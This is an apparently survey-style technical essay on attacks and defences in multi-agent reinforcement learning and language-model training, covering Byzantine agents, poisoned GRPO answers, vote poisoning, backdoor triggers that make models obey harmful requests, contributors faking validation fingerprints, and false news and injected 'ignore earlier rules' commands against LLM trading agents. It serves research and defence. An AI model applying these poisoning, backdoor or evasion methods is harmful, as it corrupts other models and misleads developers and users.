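The agent has to learn the weights $v^i$ and $\lambda^i$. When joint action $a$ takes the state from $s$ to $s'$ and the agent receives its private reward $r^i$, it calculates how far off each estimate was:

$$\psi^i = r^i - \big[V(s; v^i) - \gamma V(s'; v^i)\big], \qquad \xi^i = r^i - \bar r(s,a;\lambda^i).$$

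It then corrects the weights by a small step $\alpha$ in proportion to these errors:

$$\tilde v^i = v^i + \alpha\, \psi^i\, \phi(s), \qquad \tilde\lambda^i = \lambda^i + \alpha\, \xi^i\, f(s,a).$$

On their own, these corrections would teach each agent about its own rewards instead of the team's. The agents therefore send each other the corrected weights, and each takes an average over itself and its neighbours:

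$$v^i \leftarrow \sum_k w^{ik}\, \tilde v^k, \qquad \lambda^i \leftarrow \sum_k w^{ik}\, \tilde\lambda^k, \qquad \sum_k w^{ik} = 1.$$

These steps make up the "critic". The "actor" is the part that changes the parameters $\theta^i$ of the agent's policy $\pi^i$, by a smaller step $\beta$:

$$\theta^i \leftarrow \theta^i + \beta\, \delta^i\, \nabla_{\theta^i} \log \pi^i(a^i \mid s), \qquad \delta^i = \bar r(s,a;\lambda^i) - \big[V(s; v^i) - \gamma V(s'; v^i)\big].$$

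If $\delta^i$ is positive, the team seems to have done better than expected, and the agent becomes more likely to repeat its action. The formula for $\delta^i$ uses the estimated team reward rather than the agent's own reward, so anyone who can shift the estimates can shift the policy.

Suppose three robots receive 2, 4 and 6 points for the same joint action. Each repeatedly moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards its own reward, then averages the result with the other two robots' estimates. The corrections cancel out, and all three estimates approach the team average of 4. Zhang and colleagues proved that the agents' estimates and policies converge when the estimates are weighted sums of features. They also listed robustness against malicious attacks among the method's advantages.

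### One agent that never averages

That robustness does not extend to a dishonest participant. *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta, 2021) showed that a single agent can take over the whole network by skipping the averaging step. The attacker updates its weights from its own rewards and sends them to its neighbours as usual, but ignores everything it receives.

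In the example, suppose the robot that receives 6 points stops averaging. Its own estimate settles at 6. The other two still move towards their rewards of 2 and 4 and then average with everyone, and with a step of size $\alpha$ they settle at

$$\frac{6 + 6\alpha}{1 + 2\alpha}.$$

This is 5.5 if $\alpha = 0.1$ and 5.94 if $\alpha = 0.01$. The convergence proof requires the step size to shrink towards zero. As it shrinks, the honest robots' estimates approach 6, because the robots give their own rewards less and less weight but still give the attacker's figure a weight of one third in every round.

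Figura and colleagues prove the same for any number of honest agents. For a fixed set of policies, everyone's reward weights converge to the solution of

$$F^{\top} D\,(R^{j} - F\lambda) = 0,$$

where $F$ contains the features of every state and joint action, $D$ shows how often each occurs, and $R^j$ contains the attacker's average rewards. Without the attack, the team's average rewards would stand in place of $R^j$. The honest agents' rewards have disappeared from the equation, so their policies end up serving the attacker's goal. The attacker can also invent the rewards it learns from, which lets it choose any goal it likes. It does not need a direct link to every agent, because honest neighbours pass its influence on.

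Figura and colleagues tested the attack on five agents in a 6-by-6 grid. Each agent lost points for its distance from its own target square and for collisions. After 200 training episodes without an attacker, all five had learned to reach their targets. With an attacker, only the attacker reached its target. It acted alone, and the weights it sent accurately represented its own rewards, so it did not have to forge any messages.

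### Dropping the highest and lowest reports

The usual defence is the trimmed mean, which drops a fixed number of the highest and lowest reports and averages the rest. If four honest agents report 4, 5, 5 and 6, dropping one report from each end gives a trimmed mean of 5.

| Reports | Plain average | After dropping one at each end |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 5, 5, 6 | 5 | 5 |
| 4, 5, 5, 6 and a false 100 | 24 | 5.33 |
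| 4, 5, 5, 6 and a false 6 | 5.2 | 5.33 |
| 4, 5, 5, 6 and two false 100s | 36.67 | 29 |

Trimming removes nearly all the damage from a single false report of 100, but the result of 5.33 is still slightly biased. A liar who reports 6, as one of the honest agents does, gets the same result, and in that case the bias is slightly larger than it would be in the plain average. Two liars defeat the rule because it drops only one of their reports. Dropping two reports at each end would give 5.5.

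If the rule drops enough reports, its result for a single number lies within the range of the honest reports. *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, by Figura, Lin and colleagues (2021), shows that this guarantee fails when agents exchange several weights at once. Three honest agents receive 1, 2 and 3 points in one state, and each receives 4 points less in another. They describe the team's reward with two weights, one for the reward in the first state and one for the difference between the states. The correct weights are 2 and −4. A liar always sends 5 and −10, and the honest agents trim each weight separately.

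If the two states are equally common, the agents' weights settle at about 3.5 and −6, so they estimate the team's average reward in the first state at 3.5, more than any honest agent receives there. Trimming always removes the liar's 5 together with the lowest honest figure, which pushes the first weight up. It removes the liar's −10 together with the highest honest figure, which pushes the second weight down. The estimate for the second state depends only on the sum of the weights, so the agents compensate for the second weight being too low by raising the first further.

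Agents could avoid such errors by agreeing on all the weights as a whole. But in the standard version of that problem, the number of honest participants has to grow in proportion to the number of liars multiplied by the number of weights. Figura and colleagues therefore use the structure of the updates. Every honest correction to $\lambda$ points in the direction of the features $f$, which all agents know, and only its size depends on a private reward. An agent can therefore reduce each neighbour's message to the size of the correction it implies:

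$$\epsilon^{ij} = \frac{f^{\top}(\tilde\lambda^j - \lambda^i)}{\alpha \lVert f \rVert^2}.$$

The agent trims these single numbers, averages the rest and applies the result to its own weights. Each liar's message therefore counts as only one number. In the example, the estimated rewards for the two states become 2.5 and −2.5. The true averages are 2 and −2, so the liar still has some influence, but both estimates are now within the range of the honest values.

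### Who has to be connected to whom

Figura and colleagues prove that, with this method, the honest agents' estimates converge to a common value and their policies converge to the neighbourhood of a local optimum for the honest team, so the policies may remain some distance from that optimum. The proof assumes that each honest agent has at most $H$ Byzantine neighbours, that the network is $(2H+1)$-robust, and that the Byzantine agents' own policies eventually stop changing.

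A network is $r$-robust if, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with at least $r$ neighbours outside its own group. Having enough outside neighbours matters because trimming can remove honest reports. Suppose $H = 1$, one group of robots reports 10 and all the others report less. Each robot drops the lowest report it receives. If a robot in the group has only one neighbour outside it, that neighbour's lower report is always dropped, and the two sides may never agree. If the robot has three outside neighbours, at most one is lying and trimming removes at most one honest low report, so at least one honest low report remains.

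When every agent has a link to every other, a network of $n$ agents is $\lceil n/2 \rceil$-robust. Tolerating one Byzantine neighbour then takes five agents, and tolerating two takes nine. For networks with fewer links, the condition can be very hard to check. A direct check compares every pair of groups, and there are 28,501 pairs for ten agents and more than $10^{23}$ for fifty. The problem is coNP-complete, so a pair that breaks the condition is easy to confirm once found, but nobody knows an efficient method that always establishes that no such pair exists. A designer may therefore be unable to tell whether a large network meets the condition its defence depends on, especially if the links change as the robots move.

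### What no algorithm can guarantee

A better filter would not remove the remaining error. *On the Hardness of Decentralized Multi-Agent Policy Evaluation under Byzantine Attacks* (Hairi, Fang and colleagues, 2024) studies policy evaluation, which means estimating how much reward a given set of policies will collect. It takes the easiest case, in which every pair of agents is linked and rewards never vary. The agents must find the average return of the honest agents when up to $f$ of the $n$ agents may be Byzantine.

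The paper's first theorem shows that no algorithm can guarantee the right answer if $f$ is at least 1. Suppose four agents always receive rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The honest agents' average is 3 if the agent with 1 is Byzantine, and 2 if the agent with 4 is. If the Byzantine agent follows the algorithm perfectly, the agents with 2 and 3 receive the same messages in both cases. They therefore reach the same answer in both, and it must be wrong in at least one.

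An agent that does nothing wrong can still count as Byzantine here, because rewards are private and nobody can tell an honest agent with an unusual reward from a liar that behaves as if it had that reward. The theorem's limit is therefore real, but not necessarily harmful, since the error in this example comes only from not knowing whose reward to leave out.

Hairi and colleagues then consider a weaker goal, in which the algorithm may find any weighted average of the honest rewards with no negative weights. They ask how many honest agents can be guaranteed a positive weight. No algorithm can guarantee this for more than $|\mathcal N| - f$ of them, where $|\mathcal N|$ is the number of honest agents. Suppose the rewards are 1, 2, 2 and 4. If the agent with 4 is Byzantine, the answer must lie between 1 and 2. If the agent with 1 is Byzantine, it must lie between 2 and 4. The two agents with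 2 cannot tell these cases apart, so they must answer 2, the only value in both ranges. In the first case, however, that answer gives no weight to the honest agent with 1.

The trimmed mean gives the same answer of 2, so ignoring unusual honest agents is not simply a defect of that rule. Ignoring them can matter a great deal if only one robot in the team loses time on a particular route. If two of ten agents are Byzantine, up to two of the eight honest agents may have no influence on the result.

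Hairi and colleagues also offer an algorithm that combines the trimmed mean with ordinary learning from private rewards. They prove that the honest agents come to agree when $n \ge 3f+1$ and there is a single feature, but the value they agree on may keep changing and need not be correct. In simulations with ten agents, two of them malicious, and 40 features, the algorithm performed best overall against three kinds of attack. Even under an attack tailored to trimming, its error was comparable to that of plain averaging with no attackers. A rival rule called Krum, which selects the single report closest to the others, produced close agreement on poor estimates, so agreement among the honest agents is not evidence that their estimates are right.

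### Relaying messages over two hops

Exact learning is possible against a weaker attacker. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (Lee and Panagou, 2026) assumes that every agent is honest and that the attacker can only alter or block messages on a limited number of links. Hairi and colleagues' theorems do not apply here, because every agent's reward belongs in the average. The agents use Q-learning, in which they estimate the long-term cost of each action in each state and choose the action with the lowest estimate.

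Trimming does not produce the exact answer even here. If robot A drops robot B's report as too high but B keeps A's, then A influences B but not the reverse. The network then gives some robots more weight than others, even if no false number gets through. Exact averaging needs a filter that removes false messages and keeps every exchange mutual.

In *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lee and Panagou (2026) have agents in consensus actor-critic learning send each estimate by several routes. Agents first send their estimates to their neighbours, then pass on everything they have received. Each agent therefore gets several copies of the same estimate, directly from the sender or through neighbours they share, and can compare them. If the attacker can corrupt at most $F$ transmissions per time step and two agents share at least $r > 2F$ routes, at least $r - F$ correct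 copies arrive and at most $F$ copies can carry the same false value. An agent that waits for $r - F$ matching copies before accepting an estimate will therefore always accept the true one and never a false one. For $F = 1$ and $r = 3$, it needs two matching copies.

Mutual exchange also requires that no two agents share a borderline number of routes. Lee and Panagou call a network $(r, r')$-redundant if every two agents share either at least $r$ routes or at most $r'$, and the pairs with at least $r$ routes connect the whole network. Their method needs $r' = r - 2F - 1$. Without that gap between $r'$ and $r$, an attacker could make one agent accept its partner's estimates while the partner rejects the first agent's.

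This condition is much easier to check than robustness. If $A$ is the table that shows which agents have a direct link, the entries of $A^2 + A$ count the routes between every pair. The number of operations grows with the cube of the number of agents, so fifty agents require on the order of 125,000 operations. Lee and Panagou also show how to build suitable networks by choosing $r$ agents as hubs and linking each one to every other agent. With ten agents and one corrupted transmission, three hubs are enough, and the network needs 24 of the 45 possible links. Two corrupted transmissions require five hubs and 35 links.

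The Q-learning version needs a more redundant network because it lets the attacker corrupt $F$ links in both directions in each of the two rounds. Up to $3F$ false copies of an estimate can then reach one agent, so an agent waits for $3F+1$ matching copies and the network has to be $(6F+1, 0)$-redundant. For ten agents and a single corrupted link, the recipe then requires seven hubs and 42 of the 45 possible links. Relaying also adds traffic, since an agent with nine neighbours sends nine numbers in the first round and up to 81 in the second.

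With relayed messages, the agents' estimates converge to the same values as without an attack. Lee and Panagou tested the Q-learning version of this method on ten robots that had to complete six tasks, each requiring a pair of robots. In each round, one randomly chosen link carried false values of 10,000. The robots learned the best pair for all six tasks with relayed messages, but for only two with a trimming method.

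Lee and Panagou tested the actor-critic version on a task in which ten agents had to form a circle around a landmark. They trained it for 10,000 episodes with one or two corrupted links and repeated each experiment with five random seeds. Its rewards matched those of a team without attackers, while the trimmed mean and the projection method of Figura and colleagues settled at lower rewards. The agents used neural networks, which the proofs do not cover.

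Relaying assumes that every agent is honest. It can establish what a robot sent but not whether it was true, so if a robot lies about its own estimate, every relayed copy contains the same lie and its neighbours accept it. Digital signatures would also reveal altered messages, although they could not restore blocked ones. For teams that already sign their messages, the main benefit of relaying may therefore be a second route when a message is blocked.

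### Damage that no message filter can undo

A compromised agent can also act against the team, as in *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (Sun and Wang, 2026). A central learner announces a joint action, and an unknown group of compromised agents sees this plan and replaces its own part. The learner observes the resulting state and reward but never finds out which action the agents carried out. Screening messages would not help, because the harm comes from the actions. The rewards the learner receives are true, as with the malicious partner in Mohammadi and colleagues' work.

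Sun and Wang want the learner to find the policy with the highest return under the worst attack the compromised agents could make. They prove that no algorithm can always do this from what it observes. The compromised agents can hold back during learning, so the data may be identical whether or not they could do serious harm. In their example, the team loses nothing under the actual attack, but its shortfall under the worst possible attack grows in proportion to the number of episodes.

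They also provide a learning method. Over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, with $S$ states and $A$ joint actions, its expected total loss relative to the best guaranteed return is at most of order

$$H^2 S\sqrt{AK}$$

under the attack that takes place, ignoring slowly growing factors. To this the team has to add the full difference between that attack and the worst possible one, which it cannot measure. A long record of good results is therefore weak evidence that a team could withstand an attacker who has been waiting.

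### Learning from many datasets, some of them false

Honest agents are easier to protect when they all learn about the same thing. In Hairi and colleagues' examples, the honest agents have different rewards, so an unusual report may be true. If 100 robots instead explore identical copies of one environment, their average results for the same action should differ only by chance. *Byzantine-Robust Online and Offline Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studies this case, with a server that collects data from $m$ sources, of which a fraction $\alpha$ is corrupt. The corrupt sources can collude and send any amount of false data.

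For each action in each state, the server calculates every source's average result and puts an interval around it that narrows as the source supplies more records. It then finds the largest set of sources whose intervals all overlap and averages their results. Suppose three honest sources report averages of 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1, with intervals of 0.3 on either side. If two dishonest sources both report 7, their intervals don't overlap with the honest ones, and the server ignores them. If they both report 5.35, all five intervals overlap and the average rises to 5.14. With a hundred times as much data from each source, the intervals would extend only 0.03 on either side, so a dishonest source would have to report a value within 0.06 of each honest average to overlap with all of them.

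More honest data therefore leaves the liars less room. If each source supplies $n$ records with a typical spread of $\sigma$, the error is at most of order

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt m} + \alpha\sqrt{\log m}\right),$$

which approaches zero as $n$ grows. That would not happen if the server pooled all the records without noting where they came from. The attacker's share of the records could then cause an error of order $\alpha\sigma$ however much data there was. Nika and colleagues' limit for offline games, where an attacker can replace any fraction of the records, has the same character. Simply knowing which records came from the same source makes the difference.

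Chen and colleagues require at least $2\alpha m + 1$ sources to have data on an action in a given state before the server can judge it. Up to $\alpha m$ of those sources may be corrupt, which still leaves an honest majority. With ten sources, two of them corrupt, the server needs data from five. If too few sources have tried an action, the offline version of the method gives that action the lowest possible value. Corrupt sources therefore cannot promote a rarely tried action by inventing excellent results for it, but the learner may also miss a good action that few honest sources have tried.

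Corrupt sources can also withhold their data, so in the worst case all $2\alpha m + 1$ sources have to be honest. There are only $(1-\alpha)m$ honest sources, which is enough only if

$$\alpha \le \frac{1}{3}\left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right).$$

The method can therefore tolerate corruption in just under a third of the sources. In the offline version, the honest sources need to provide this coverage only for the actions of one good policy, and the learned policy then does nearly as well as that one.

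The server also has to limit the influence of large datasets, since a corrupt source can claim to have millions of records. It treats each of the $2\alpha m$ largest datasets as if it were the same size as the largest of the rest. If four of the ten sources each have a million records for an action and the other six have 100, the server gives all ten the same weight, and the extra records do not reduce the guaranteed error. Chen and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this loss, because the large datasets might be the corrupt ones.

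When agents learn while they act, the server can prevent such imbalances by giving all the honest agents the same policy. An agent asks for an update only when the number of times it has tried some action in some state has doubled. The server accepts a limited number of requests from each agent, so that corrupt agents cannot flood it. Over $K$ episodes, the honest agents' total loss compared with the best policy is at most of order

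$$(1 + \alpha\sqrt m)\, H^2 S \sqrt{AmK},$$

again ignoring slowly growing factors, where $A$ is now the number of actions open to one agent. With 100 agents, ten corrupt ones double this bound.

All of these limits depend on the fraction of corrupt sources, not on the amount of false data. An attacker who cannot get past the filter with two sources may therefore do better by registering more. If two of ten sources are already corrupt and the attacker adds four Sybil identities, the attacker controls six of fourteen sources and the guarantee no longer holds.

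## Poisoned samples and ratings in the training of language models

A trimmed mean works on the robots' numerical estimates, but written answers can't be ranked or averaged. When machines train language models on one another's answers, each machine has to accept or reject each whole text, usually by checking little more than the final result.

### One score for every word

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. After a first round of training on a large body of text, developers shape the model's behaviour in a phase called post-training. A common method for this phase is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which suits tasks that a program can mark, such as arithmetic and coding. The model writes a group of $G$ answers to the same question $p$. The program gives answer $i$ a reward $r_i$, typically 1 if the result is correct and in the right format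 and 0 otherwise. GRPO then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu_r}{\sigma_r},$$

where $\mu_r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If 3 of 12 answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage $\hat A_i$ of 1.73 and each wrong one an advantage of −0.58. In its simplest form, the method changes the model's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

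$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{\hat A_i}{|a_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|a_i|}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid p, a_{i,<t}),$$

where $a_{i,t}$ is token $t$ of answer $i$, $a_{i,<t}$ stands for the tokens before it and $|a_i|$ is the answer's length. The model becomes more likely to write the tokens of answers with a positive advantage.

The weakness is that $\hat A_i$ does not vary with $t$. A correct solution with an irrelevant sentence in the middle earns the same reward as one without it, so training reinforces the sentence along with the solution. Some systems score individual steps, but even they do not score every word.

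### One malicious machine in four

GRPO is easy to divide among independent machines because they only have to exchange text, which is tiny compared with a model's parameters. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) describes two ways to share the work. In the horizontal arrangement, all machines answer the same questions and each contributes part of every group of answers. In the vertical arrangement, each machine chooses its own questions and supplies whole groups. Either way, every machine receives all the answers, calculates the rewards itself and updates its own model.

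The experiments used four machines, one of them malicious, and models with 1.5 billion parameters. Each training round covered 32 questions with 12 answers each. The attacker submitted answers that passed the automatic check but contained unwanted content. The main measure was how often the honest machines' models then produced the same content. The results are averages over five runs.

| What the attacker taught | Effect on the honest models |
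|---|---|
| An irrelevant phrase in solutions to maths problems | In almost 100% of answers after about 40 rounds |
| A false sum, 2 + 2 = 5 | Success rate of about 90% |
| Use of an outside code library that the attacker could control | Success rate of just over 50% |
| Needlessly long solutions | Answers more than twice as long |

The attacker's solutions stated the false sum but still earned full reward because they then continued with the correct value. The honest models sometimes used the 5 in later steps instead, and their accuracy fell on questions that involved this sum. The library attack did less well, partly because the models often didn't need the library's functions to solve problems. With models of 3 billion parameters, most attacks took longer to succeed, but the one that lengthened answers had a larger effect.

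An attacker does not need to know the correct answers. When Blagoev and colleagues withheld them from the malicious machine, it generated several solutions to each question and took the most common result as correct. The attacks they tested this way worked as well as they had when the machine was given the answers.

### How many poisoned answers it takes

The advantage formula shows how the attacker's influence depends on its share of a group. Suppose a share $q$ of the answers is poisoned and earns 1, while all the others earn 0. Each poisoned answer then has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$, and their combined pull is proportional to

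$$q\sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}} = \sqrt{q(1-q)}.$$

The effect is largest when half the answers are poisoned, but poisoning a fifth of them produces 80% of the maximum effect. This is because each poisoned answer stands out more from the group when there are fewer of them.

The attack weakens when honest machines also answer correctly. If one of four machines is malicious, it contributes three of the answers in a horizontal group of 12. When the nine honest answers are all wrong, each poisoned answer has an advantage of 1.73. When six of the nine are right, the advantage falls to 0.58, and the six clean solutions have the same advantage. The attack is therefore strongest early in training or on hard questions, when fewer honest answers are right.

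In the vertical arrangement, the attacker avoids this competition because it supplies the whole group. It can fill half of the group with poisoned solutions and the rest with nonsense that earns no reward. Blagoev and colleagues found that reducing the malicious share hardly weakened the false-sum attack in the vertical arrangement. In the horizontal arrangement, however, the irrelevant-phrase attack failed when the share was very low. The effect depends on the share of machines that are malicious, so two out of eight have the same effect as one out of four.

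### Checking probability and asking a judge

The first of the two defences they tested works only if all machines have the same model. Each machine runs its own copy over an incoming answer and checks that every token is among the 50 most probable at that point. This check stopped the irrelevant phrase and the outside library, which the shared model would have been very unlikely to write. It did not stop the false sum, apparently because "5" was probable enough to pass.

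The second defence also works when the machines have different models. A separate language model rejects answers with errors or irrelevant content, which then get a reward of zero. This completely stopped the attacks that used the phrase and the library. The honest models still learned the false sum at first, but unlearned it after about 50 rounds.

The judge had 14 billion parameters and wrote a criticism before each verdict. In a separate test, it accepted under 4% of the poisoned answers but also rejected a quarter of the good solutions. When it gave only a verdict, it accepted 95% of the good solutions and 86% of the answers with the irrelevant phrase. A larger judge, with 32 billion parameters, was better at recognising good solutions but accepted 37% of the answers with irrelevant phrases. When the model being trained acted as its own judge, it learned to accept everything, because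 training rewarded it only for good answers, not for good verdicts.

Neither defence stopped the needlessly long answers. To produce them, the attacker had the shared model write 80 answers to each question and submitted the longest correct one. Every token was therefore one the shared model could have chosen, and the judge had no error to find. An honest machine could have submitted the same text by chance, so no single answer shows that the attacker was selecting for length.

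Blagoev and colleagues suggest a limit on length for each kind of task. A softer version would be a penalty like the one that Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, used so that people could tell a model how long to think:

$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{task}} - \alpha\,\lvert l_{\text{target}} - l\rvert.$$

With their setting of $\alpha = 0.0003$, an answer 2,000 tokens longer than its target loses 0.6 points. They did not design or test this penalty as a defence, and hard questions may need long answers.

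Exact recomputation would be a stronger check. Machines that have the same model, publish the random seed behind each answer and use software that gives identical results on different hardware can regenerate one another's answers and reject any that differ by even a single token. This should also stop the long answers if the attacker cannot choose the seed, because the attacker could no longer pick from 80 attempts. *Verde* presents such software from Gensyn, where two of the attack study's three authors work. They did not test it against their attacks.

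### What running projects can verify

Projects that accept answers from strangers have developed checks, mainly to catch participants who want payment without doing the work. INTELLECT-2 was a 2025 project by Prime Intellect to train a model with 32 billion parameters. Volunteers' machines generated the answers, and trusted machines checked them and did the training.

Each volunteer's machine sent a compact fingerprint of the model's internal activations along with its answer. A trusted validator ran the same model over the finished text, which can be up to 100 times faster than writing it, and compared the activations. It checked only a random sample of answers, so cheats could not know which ones were safe to fake. A fixed formula assigned the questions so nobody could pick easy ones. If an answer failed a check, the project rejected the file and penalised and expelled the contributor.

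Covenant AI's grail system used similar fingerprints. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) reports a live deployment in which anonymous contributors helped train models with 7 billion parameters. For each token it checks, the validator accepts 201 of 121,921 possible fingerprint values, so a guess has a 0.16% chance of passing at one position and about a 1 in $2^{148}$ chance of passing at all 16 positions checked.

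Templar Research's *grail-v0* describes how contributors still got around the fingerprints. A fingerprint proves that the correct model processed the text, but not that the model wrote it. Some contributors generated answers with a smaller, cheaper model and then ran the correct model over the text to produce valid fingerprints. Others changed the first few tokens to give away the solution, which made the answers much shorter because the model no longer had to work it out.

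The developers therefore added a check on how probable the chosen tokens are under the correct model, looking mainly at the least probable tenth. Because honest answers sometimes fail this check, grail banned contributors only if many of their answers failed. A false sum changes very few tokens, so an answer containing one would probably pass. A long answer picked from many attempts would probably pass too, since the correct model wrote it.

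The system also trained on answers while the validators were still checking them, so a contributor with a good record could influence about six minutes of training before a ban. The developers report that this did not destabilise learning. That is only weak evidence against poisoning, because in Blagoev and colleagues' experiments only the library attack clearly lowered the honest models' rewards. However, six minutes allowed at most eight training steps, and the attacks in those experiments generally needed 20 rounds or more to take effect.

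To discourage Sybil identities, grail scored contributors by the fourth power of their share of the answers. Someone who split their work equally between two identities would get $2 \times (1/2)^4$, or one eighth, of the score they would get with one. This removes the profit from splitting but may not deter an attacker who does not care about payment.

Few of these systems have run continuously. Own Your Mind's *Templar's Exit* reports that Covenant AI left Bittensor, the network that hosted grail, in April 2026. In Gensyn's *RL Swarm*, volunteers' machines train with GRPO and share answers while a fixed model assigns the rewards. By May 2026, however, Gensyn listed no active official groups.

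The fingerprint method in INTELLECT-2 also relies on a trusted party to repeat the calculation, as *VeriLLM* (2025) points out. Checks on answers do not cover every kind of shared training. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026) describes how, when a model is split among several machines, a participant that holds only one middle part can implant a hidden behaviour.

### Votes from ordinary users

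Many questions have no answer that a program can check, so developers also train models on people's ratings. If a company trains its model on users' votes, those votes become a shared reward source, much like the delivery robots' team score. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), a study from MIT, tested whether one person's votes have any effect among thousands of others.

In one attack, the attacker is an ordinary user who can write prompts and vote answers up or down but cannot write the answers. The user asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then votes for the false one when it appears. The randomness matters because the user can't reward an answer the model never gives, and rewarding one it always gives changes the model little. Training on these votes makes the model more likely to give the false statement, even when someone asks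 an ordinary question about the subject.

The researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 2,000 simulated ratings, 10% of them poisoned. They then measured how often it chose the false one of two options.

| What the votes promoted | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A made-up animal | 5% | 51% |
| The same, with the target question added to the attacker's prompt | 5% | 65% |
| False financial news | 34% | 81% |

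The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed. A rate of 51% is about what guessing between two options would produce, so in the first case the votes removed the model's ability to reject the falsehood but did not make the model reliably choose it.

For the financial news, 100 poisoned votes among 10,000 honest ones still led the model to choose the false option 73% of the time. The number of poisoned votes mattered more than their share. Hillel and colleagues suggest this is because the poisoned votes all push in the same direction, while most honest votes concern other subjects and do not counteract them. Trimming would not help here, since there may be no honest votes on the attacker's subject.

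The effect was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With up to 5,000 ratings, 40% of them poisoned, it went back to its original answers about the animal and the news. With 5,000 poisoned ratings out of 10,000, false content appeared in only 16% of answers. Insecure code was the exception. After 200 poisoned votes, 60% of the programs the model wrote skipped a standard security check. The researchers think it is easier to make a model prefer something it already knows how to do than to teach it a new fact.

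The results also depend on the training method. The main experiments used KTO, which learns from individual upvotes and downvotes. With DPO, which learns from pairs of answers, the model chose the false option about the animal in only 11% of cases. The figures suggest that DPO was much less vulnerable, although Hillel and colleagues call the effects comparable.

The attack also assumes that the company does not screen the ratings and that one person can contribute hundreds of them. A company could limit votes per account, though an attacker could respond with more accounts. The company could also discard votes on answers that the user's prompt dictated. The researchers did not test either measure and could not examine safeguards that commercial systems may already have.

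### Poisoning two training stages

Post-training usually has several stages, often with data from different suppliers. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. Developers then train it on people's preferences, either directly with DPO or with PPO, using a separate reward model first trained to predict those preferences. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when an attacker poisons more than one stage.

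The attacker wanted to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. In this case, the trigger was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The researchers used four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and measured the attack success rate as the share of harmful requests containing the trigger that the model obeyed.

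Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples used in fine-tuning (2%) gave the backdoor a success rate above 90%. Preference training on clean data then reduced that rate to almost zero, but the backdoor was only inactive, and a small amount of poison in the preference data could reactivate it. The table gives results for the smallest model with DPO.

| Refusal examples poisoned | Preference pairs poisoned | Attack success rate |
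|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0% | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues compare the second and third rows as two ways to use a total budget of 1.5%, but the percentages refer to datasets of different sizes, so the number of poisoned examples differs. The split attack also reached a high success rate earlier in training, but the gain in the final rate was small because DPO poisoning alone already achieved 92.8%.

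With PPO, poisoning only the fine-tuning data or only the preference data had almost no effect, even when 5% of it was poisoned. Poisoning both worked on the larger models but not on the smallest. Sanderson and colleagues call this the "single-attacker illusion", because testing each stage separately would have revealed nothing alarming.

The poison in both stages has to use the same trigger to have this effect. When two attackers worked independently with different triggers, each trigger had a separate effect, and the later-stage trigger dominated when a prompt contained both. An extra clean stage can also help the defender. In a sequence of fine-tuning, DPO and PPO, clean DPO training weakened the first backdoor so much that the poisoned reward model could not revive it.

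Sanderson and colleagues left out GRPO because no outside ratings enter the training when a single trusted organisation runs it. However, attackers can still poison the prompts. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) describes a backdoor implanted through the prompts alone, in training where a program assigns all the rewards.

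## False items in news feeds and web pages that many agents read

On 23 April 2013, a group called the Syrian Electronic Army took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of an attack on the White House. Within three minutes, the companies in the S&P 500 lost an estimated $136 billion in value. The hackers could move the market without access to any trader's computer because people and programs across the market were reading the same source.

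Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, argue that trading agents built on language models make this kind of attack easier. Stockbrokers such as Robinhood now let customers connect AI agents that trade for them, and many of these agents probably read the same news and follow similar rules. Their mistakes would then add up instead of cancelling out. Suppose false news leads 500 agents to trade 16,000 dollars each. If each agent reads a different false story, and the stories are as likely to favour buying as selling, most of the orders cancel out, leaving a typical imbalance of about $\sqrt{500}$ times 16,000 dollars, or 360,000 dollars. If all 500 read the same story and react alike, the imbalance is 8 million dollars.

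Unlike the poisoned answers and ratings in the previous section, a false post can mislead a trading agent at run time, after the agent has finished learning.

### One post against one trading agent

Wang and Saxena tested a simple agent of the kind a private investor might use. For each decision, a short program sends a stock's recent prices, technical indicators and news to GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, which replies with an order to buy, sell or hold. The attacker can only post text on public channels that the agent's news feed collects from, and doesn't know which model the agent uses.

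The study covers about 10,000 decisions on 15 American stocks. In its main comparison, false news changed 62% of decisions, while injected instructions, such as commands to ignore earlier rules, changed only 14%. Any change in the action or the number of shares counted as a success. Chance does not explain the changes, because 150 repeated decisions without an attack all came out the same. Excluding injected instructions aimed at tools the agent did not have raises their success rate only to 16%. False news probably succeeded more often because the agent's own rules tell it to trade on news, whereas the injected commands conflict with those rules.

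The false news came in five kinds, each with five templates.

| Kind of false news | What the post contains | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Single false fact | A concrete event, such as an executive's arrest | 79.1% |
| False indicators | An invented set of technical trading signals | 64.8% |
| Apparent agreement | One conclusion, credited to several sources | 61.6% |
| Selected evidence | A few indicators, with advice to use only those | 52.5% |
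| Sentiment | A claim that opinion has shifted, without facts | 50.7% |

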